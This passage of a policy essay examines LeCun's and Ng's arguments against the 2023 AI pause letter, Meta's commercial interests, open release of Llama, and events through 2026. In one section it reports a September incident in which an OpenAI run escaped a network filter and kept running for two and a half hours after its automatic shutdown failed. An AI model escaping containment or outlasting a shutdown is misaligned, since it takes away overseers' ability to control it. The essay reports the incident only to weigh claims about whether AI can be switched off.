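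If this is right, LeCun's history was wrong about the stopping of the press but partly right about the motive. Rulers do sometimes hold back a useful technology to protect their power. It is less clear that this made the empire a backwater. Coşgel and colleagues note that wages, and probably literacy, were lower there than in north-western Europe, so fewer people would have bought books. Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History* lists other explanations for the late start, including opposition from scribes and the difficulty of printing Arabic.

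LeCun also oversimplified the Church's position. The Church began using the press soon after its invention, to print indulgences and other things, as the National Catholic Reporter noted in an article on Margaret Meserve's history of papal printing. It later burned books and published an index of forbidden ones, but it did not ban printing outright. Because it regulated the products and left the technology alone, LeCun's rule would not have prevented the censorship he condemned.

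The analogy with Ottoman printing fits the pause letter poorly. The Ottomans took nearly three centuries to authorize printing in Arabic characters, while FLI asked for a pause of at least six months that would have left existing AI systems in use. Printers also spread their machines by selling books to the public, so any warning in their history applies to the product regulation that LeCun supports.

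The comparison to a ban on the printing press fits the American restrictions of June 2026 better than the proposed 2023 pause, because the restrictions kept people from using finished models. The government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both models entirely for several weeks to comply. LeCun made the comparison at VivaTech, where he said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" (TechCentral.ie, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026). But he had accepted in 2023 that governments should intervene when a product endangers the public. To object consistently, he would need to show that these models were not dangerous enough to justify the block, and the history of printing is not evidence of that.

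### Could the laboratories have stopped?

Ng doubted that competing companies and countries would slow down voluntarily, and thought it would be "terrible innovation policy" for governments to force them. He preferred more safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding for basic research. Much of this was also in FLI's letter, so the two sides agreed on more than the argument over the pause suggests.

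He added that six months would make little difference on a 50-year journey to human-level AI. This argument depends on his forecast, because six months is 1% of 50 years but 10% of five.

FLI noted that few companies were involved and argued that nobody would win by launching a system they could not control. It believed the companies would like to pause but felt pressure to keep going, which a public commitment by all of them would relieve. This is a reason for an agreement, but not a way to reach one. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, later proposed a method in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause certain work whenever a model fails, and notify the other developers.

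Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem three years later. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, yet both would be better off if both slowed down. This supports both Ng's view that no company would stop alone for long and FLI's view that the companies needed a joint commitment.

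In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had unilaterally paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. It said its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Anthropic said its own guardrails made such a pause unnecessary, and neither company stopped development altogether, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

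The second pause followed the escape through the network filter. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. A leading company can evidently halt its most important work for 11 days in a competitive market. But OpenAI was reacting to a specific failure, it chose when to stop and resume, and its rivals did not have to join. FLI had wanted all the laboratories to stop as a precaution, for far longer, and in a way that outsiders could verify.

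The September incident also tested Ng's claim that AI is safer than a pathogen because governments can make companies shut down their servers. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot reported that the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Ng was right that people could switch it off, but agents can do a lot in two and a half hours, and switching off a server does not undo a hack. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

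The June restriction shows that a government can cut off access to a model quickly. It is weaker evidence that governments could enforce a pause in training, because companies train models in private and other countries would also have to stop.

Many people in the industry now want such a mechanism. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

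They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, and wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to do so. They thus largely conceded Ng's point that a pause was not workable in 2023. But they saw this as a reason to build the tools, whereas Ng had seen it as a reason to drop the idea. Competition law may also be an obstacle. When Sam Altman backed a call by Amodei to slow development that September, their agreement helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

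## Did LeCun's stance follow Meta's interests?

LeCun's opposition to the pause suited Meta in most ways, but his pay from Meta was probably not the reason for it. He had argued against fears of an AI takeover before the company had a chatbot to protect, he contradicted Meta about LLMs while he worked there, and he has continued to oppose a slowdown since he left. He also seems to have influenced Meta on open release (publishing a model so that others can run and change it) more than Meta influenced him.

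### What Meta said

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, rejected the pause in an interview with Nikkei Asia on 5 April 2023, two days before the livestream. When asked about FLI's request, he answered "No", according to Fox Business' *Facebook chief Zuckerberg consumed by race to launch AI*. He said Meta invested in responsible development all the time, but that it was very hard to stop progress and decide what to change. He said people often had to understand how a technology evolves before they could make it safe. He thought a pause would be unrealistic and ineffective.

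Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, gave Fox Business a statement that defended open research but did not directly address a pause. She said the best way to make AI safer and more capable was to work with the entire AI community, and that openness about research "holds the industry accountable to innovate responsibly".

Bosworth and LeCun agreed most closely about timing. Bosworth said that understanding comes before safety, and LeCun made the same point with his seatbelt analogy. But Bosworth sounded more like Ng about whether a pause was practical. Ng told the livestream audience that a pause could not be implemented. LeCun said little about practicality, and he would have objected even to a pause that worked, because he thought it wrong to slow the growth of knowledge.

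Bosworth left out much of LeCun's case. He did not distinguish research from products, predict that a different design would replace LLMs, or discuss whether machines would want power. His answer was short, so the omissions prove little, but the two men do not seem to have been using the same talking points.

LeCun defended his industry in the livestream. He said technology companies had themselves found many of the problems with social networks and tried to correct them. He credited non-autoregressive language models with greatly improving the detection of hate speech. He also said he had no part in Meta's content or privacy policies.

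### A company trying to catch up

Meta was behind its rivals in chatbots. In November 2022, FAIR released Galactica, an LLM trained on scientific texts, and withdrew it after three days of criticism because it invented research papers and gave dangerous answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT 12 days later (Goldman, 2024, *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*). In January 2023, LeCun called ChatGPT's technology "not particularly innovative". Carpenter thought the headline about his remark read like "sour grapes" (2023, *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*).

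Meta announced its model LLaMA on 24 February. It offered LLaMA to researchers and was not yet using it in its products, according to *Mark Zuckerberg responds to the ChatGPT A.I. race* (Wagner and Bass, 2023). LeCun blamed the restricted access on the reaction to Meta's previous release, when people "threw vitriol at our face". The full model leaked online within weeks.

By April, Meta had a new generative AI team, and Bosworth said that he, Zuckerberg and the chief product officer, Chris Cox, were spending most of their time on it. *Three of Meta's top execs* (Pringle, 2023) reported that the company planned to start earning money from the technology by December. For example, an advertiser could ask the AI for images that would appeal to different audiences. Advertising had brought in nearly $115 billion in 2021, so a 1% increase in that revenue would be worth over $1 billion a year.

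Meta therefore wanted LLMs to keep improving, but the proposed pause did not obviously threaten the company. A halt on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have restricted OpenAI first, because it had built GPT-4, and then the rivals closest to matching it. Meta could have kept training models up to GPT-4's level.

A six-month pause starting at the end of March 2023 would have ended that September. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and Goldman wrote that Meta's models had mostly caught up by the Llama 3 releases in April and July 2024. By that account, Meta was about 13 to 16 months from mostly catching up with the leaders when the letter came out. A pause might have let Meta close part of that gap while OpenAI's most advanced training was suspended.

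But a pause could have hurt Meta. FLI had asked for "at least" six months, and a longer halt might have delayed Llama 3 while OpenAI kept selling and refining GPT-4. OpenAI could also have kept gathering user data, which LeCun considered its main advantage. FLI's longer-term proposals, which included liability for harm and the tracking of capable systems, were a clearer threat to Meta. Both are hard to combine with open release, because a developer cannot withdraw copies that other people already have.

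Commercial interest is a poor guide to who supported the pause. If Meta had considered only its own interests, it might have welcomed six months in which OpenAI could not move ahead, but LeCun opposed the letter. Elon Musk signed it and launched his own AI company, xAI, within months.

### LeCun and the open release of Llama

LeCun cared about openness before he joined Facebook. Goldman wrote that when Zuckerberg was recruiting him in 2013, LeCun first asked whether the company would publish its work as open source. Zuckerberg told him not to worry, because Facebook already did this with its platform software.

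After ChatGPT's success, LeCun proposed openly releasing Meta's language model, according to GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up*. The company's lawyers warned that this could attract regulators, but Zuckerberg sided with LeCun. According to Windows Central, LeCun later said he had agreed to develop the model only if it was open source and free. Both accounts make the first LLaMA sound more open than it was, since researchers had to apply for access and could not use it commercially.

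The leak helped the case for a wider release. LeCun told Goldman that the demand surprised Meta's leaders, and that people wrote to say the model could create an entire industry. The leaders then held weekly calls about whether to release the next version openly. LeCun and Pineau were in favour, and thought it would help Meta catch up at a lower cost. Other executives asked how the company would make money from a free product, and what would happen if somebody used it for hacking. LeCun said Zuckerberg finally decided, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

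While this debate was going on, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley objected to the leak in a 6 June letter to Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They accepted that open models could help research and competition, but thought that Meta should have expected the leak and that it appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment. They complained that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be someone's son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They also noted that LeCun, as Meta's chief AI scientist, had called open models key to the company's commercial success. LeCun therefore knew that the policy he favoured on principle was also good for business.

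In June, Fortune (2023) wrote that it was "probably no coincidence" that LeCun's employer was firmly in the open-source camp. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, free for research and commercial use, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a special licence.

### Zuckerberg and Clegg on AI risk

Zuckerberg discussed AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast that June. Like LeCun, he thought that current models were far from superintelligence. He worried that too much attention to remote dangers would leave companies less prepared for fraud and scams. He also separated intelligence from autonomy, comparing a future AI to the neocortex, the part of the brain that reasons in the service of more primitive impulses. LeCun similarly claimed that intelligence does not supply its own goals. Zuckerberg also shared LeCun's view that companies already show greater than human intelligence.

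But Zuckerberg was more cautious than LeCun. He said that when serious people raise an existential concern about your work, you have to think about it. He wanted progress on governing autonomy "before we build the capacity" for machines to make many decisions on their own, whereas LeCun thought such work was premature. Zuckerberg was confident that open release was beneficial at the time, but had not decided whether it would still be right as AI approached superintelligence.

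Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, sounded more like LeCun when he defended Llama 2 on the BBC the day after its release. He called the models "quite stupid" and compared them to gigantic auto-fill tools (Taylor, 2023, *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*). He said many warnings of existential threats concerned models that did not yet exist.

This argument suited Meta, which had just given its model away and needed the public to think its models were harmless. But LeCun went further and called LLMs a passing fad, which was much less helpful to Meta because it also needed customers to think the models had a future.

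### The accusation about his salary

On the forum LessWrong, commenters on LeCun's April 2023 argument with Yudkowsky applied to him the novelist Upton Sinclair's saying that it is difficult to make a man understand something when "his salary depends on his not understanding it". Another commenter guessed that LeCun wrote his posts as if "someone from Facebook HR is reading every tweet". Yudkowsky also brought up LeCun's job, but he criticized LeCun's conduct rather than his motives, accusing him of contributing to teenage depression through Facebook.

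One forum commenter replied that if Meta had gagged LeCun, he could have kept quiet. The commenter doubted that the company told him how much time to spend ridiculing people who worried about AI, and thought the ridicule was more like "a personal chip on the shoulder". This is an argument against the idea that he wrote under orders, but not against Sinclair's point that a person can be sincere and still be biased by his pay.

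The best evidence that LeCun's stance did not follow Meta's interests is that he had argued in a 2019 essay, "Don't Fear the Terminator," that AI would have no drive to dominate. This is not decisive, because he had already worked at Facebook for more than five years. But the company gained little from the essay, since it then used AI mostly behind the scenes, to rank posts and moderate content, and had no big plans for a chatbot.

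LeCun's public disagreement with Meta about LLMs also counts against the charge. In June 2023 he predicted the end of LLMs, and that same month Zuckerberg told employees that Meta was building generative AI into all its products. An employee protecting his salary would have been unlikely to make that prediction.

Business Insider's *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth says Elon Musk's call to pause AI development* (2023) reported that prominent people outside Meta also opposed the pause. Bill Gates did not think asking one group to pause would solve the problem, and the investor Bill Ackman feared a pause would help America's enemies. This is weaker evidence, because Gates co-founded Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, and so was hardly disinterested.

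LeCun questions his opponents' motives too. He told Forlini that people working on AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risks. Such charges can justify checking someone's arguments more carefully, but they cannot show that the arguments are wrong.

### Three explanations

LeCun may have repeated Meta's line, helped to make it, or reached the same conclusion independently. These explanations predict different things:

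| Explanation | Before the chatbot race | While he worked at Meta | After he left |
|---|---|---|---|
| He repeated Meta's line | He has no firm view, or a different one | He avoids contradicting Meta in public | His view changes, or he loses interest |
| He helped to make it | He already holds the view | He argues for it internally, and executives adopt it | He keeps his view, but Meta may abandon it |
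| They agreed independently | He already holds the view | He and Meta give their own reasons, and sometimes disagree | He keeps his view, and Meta follows its own interests |

The first explanation fits badly, given the 2019 essay and LeCun's remarks about LLMs. The second fits open release well because, according to several accounts, LeCun argued for it and Zuckerberg agreed. But LeCun was not the only cause. Zuckerberg also gave a business reason in July 2024, saying that open release did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to their models.

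LeCun and Meta more likely opposed the pause independently. Bosworth had practical reasons for refusing, and no source shows that he got them from LeCun. But their agreement was not entirely a coincidence, since LeCun had chosen an employer that shared his belief in openness, and Meta had kept him as its chief scientist. His job may still have affected which dangers he took seriously, but that is almost impossible to test.

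### After Meta

LeCun's departure from Meta is a partial test of whether his stance followed the company's interests. The first report that he planned to leave and start a company came on 11 November 2025 (Smith, 2025), and LeCun confirmed it a week later. He had spent 12 years at Meta, the last seven as chief AI scientist (Fortune, 2025). Meta was turning further towards LLMs under a new AI chief, Alexandr Wang, while LeCun thought Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by them. Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, saw his exit as a sign of how far Zuckerberg had moved from looking for the next breakthrough to copying ChatGPT.

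LeCun still opposed slowing AI down in his remarks in Paris and Seoul in 2026, after he had left Meta. If his Meta salary had been the main reason for his opposition, he would probably have softened his position once the company stopped paying him.

He did become franker about Meta itself. According to The Decoder, he said in an interview about his departure that the company had "fudged a little bit" when it published test results for Llama 4, its April 2025 model, by using different versions for different tests. If he knew this earlier and kept it to himself, his job may have limited what he said about Meta's products, even if it did not determine his views on AI risk.

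The test is only partial because LeCun now has his own company, AMI Labs, to promote. It has raised over $1 billion for its work on world models, according to Brown University (2026). In a talk the university reported, LeCun dismissed the industry's bet on LLMs as "complete BS". Investors have more reason to fund AMI Labs if they believe him. Meta did not plan to invest, but the two companies intended to form a partnership, so LeCun had not cut all ties with Meta.

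LeCun had doubted LLMs for years before he founded AMI Labs, so the company probably grew out of those doubts. AMI Labs would have mixed interests in a new pause, as Meta did in 2023. Limits on the most powerful LLMs would slow its rivals, but broad limits on AI research could stop its own work.

Meta has moved away from the open-source policy that LeCun helped to establish. In 2024 Zuckerberg called open source "the path forward", but his memo on superintelligence the following year did not mention it, and Quartz reported that executives had discussed investing less in Llama. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* reported that Meta might keep its next model, code-named Avocado, closed and sell access to it. LeCun kept arguing for open models as Meta's interest in them faded, which is hard to explain if he had only been repeating the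 company's position.
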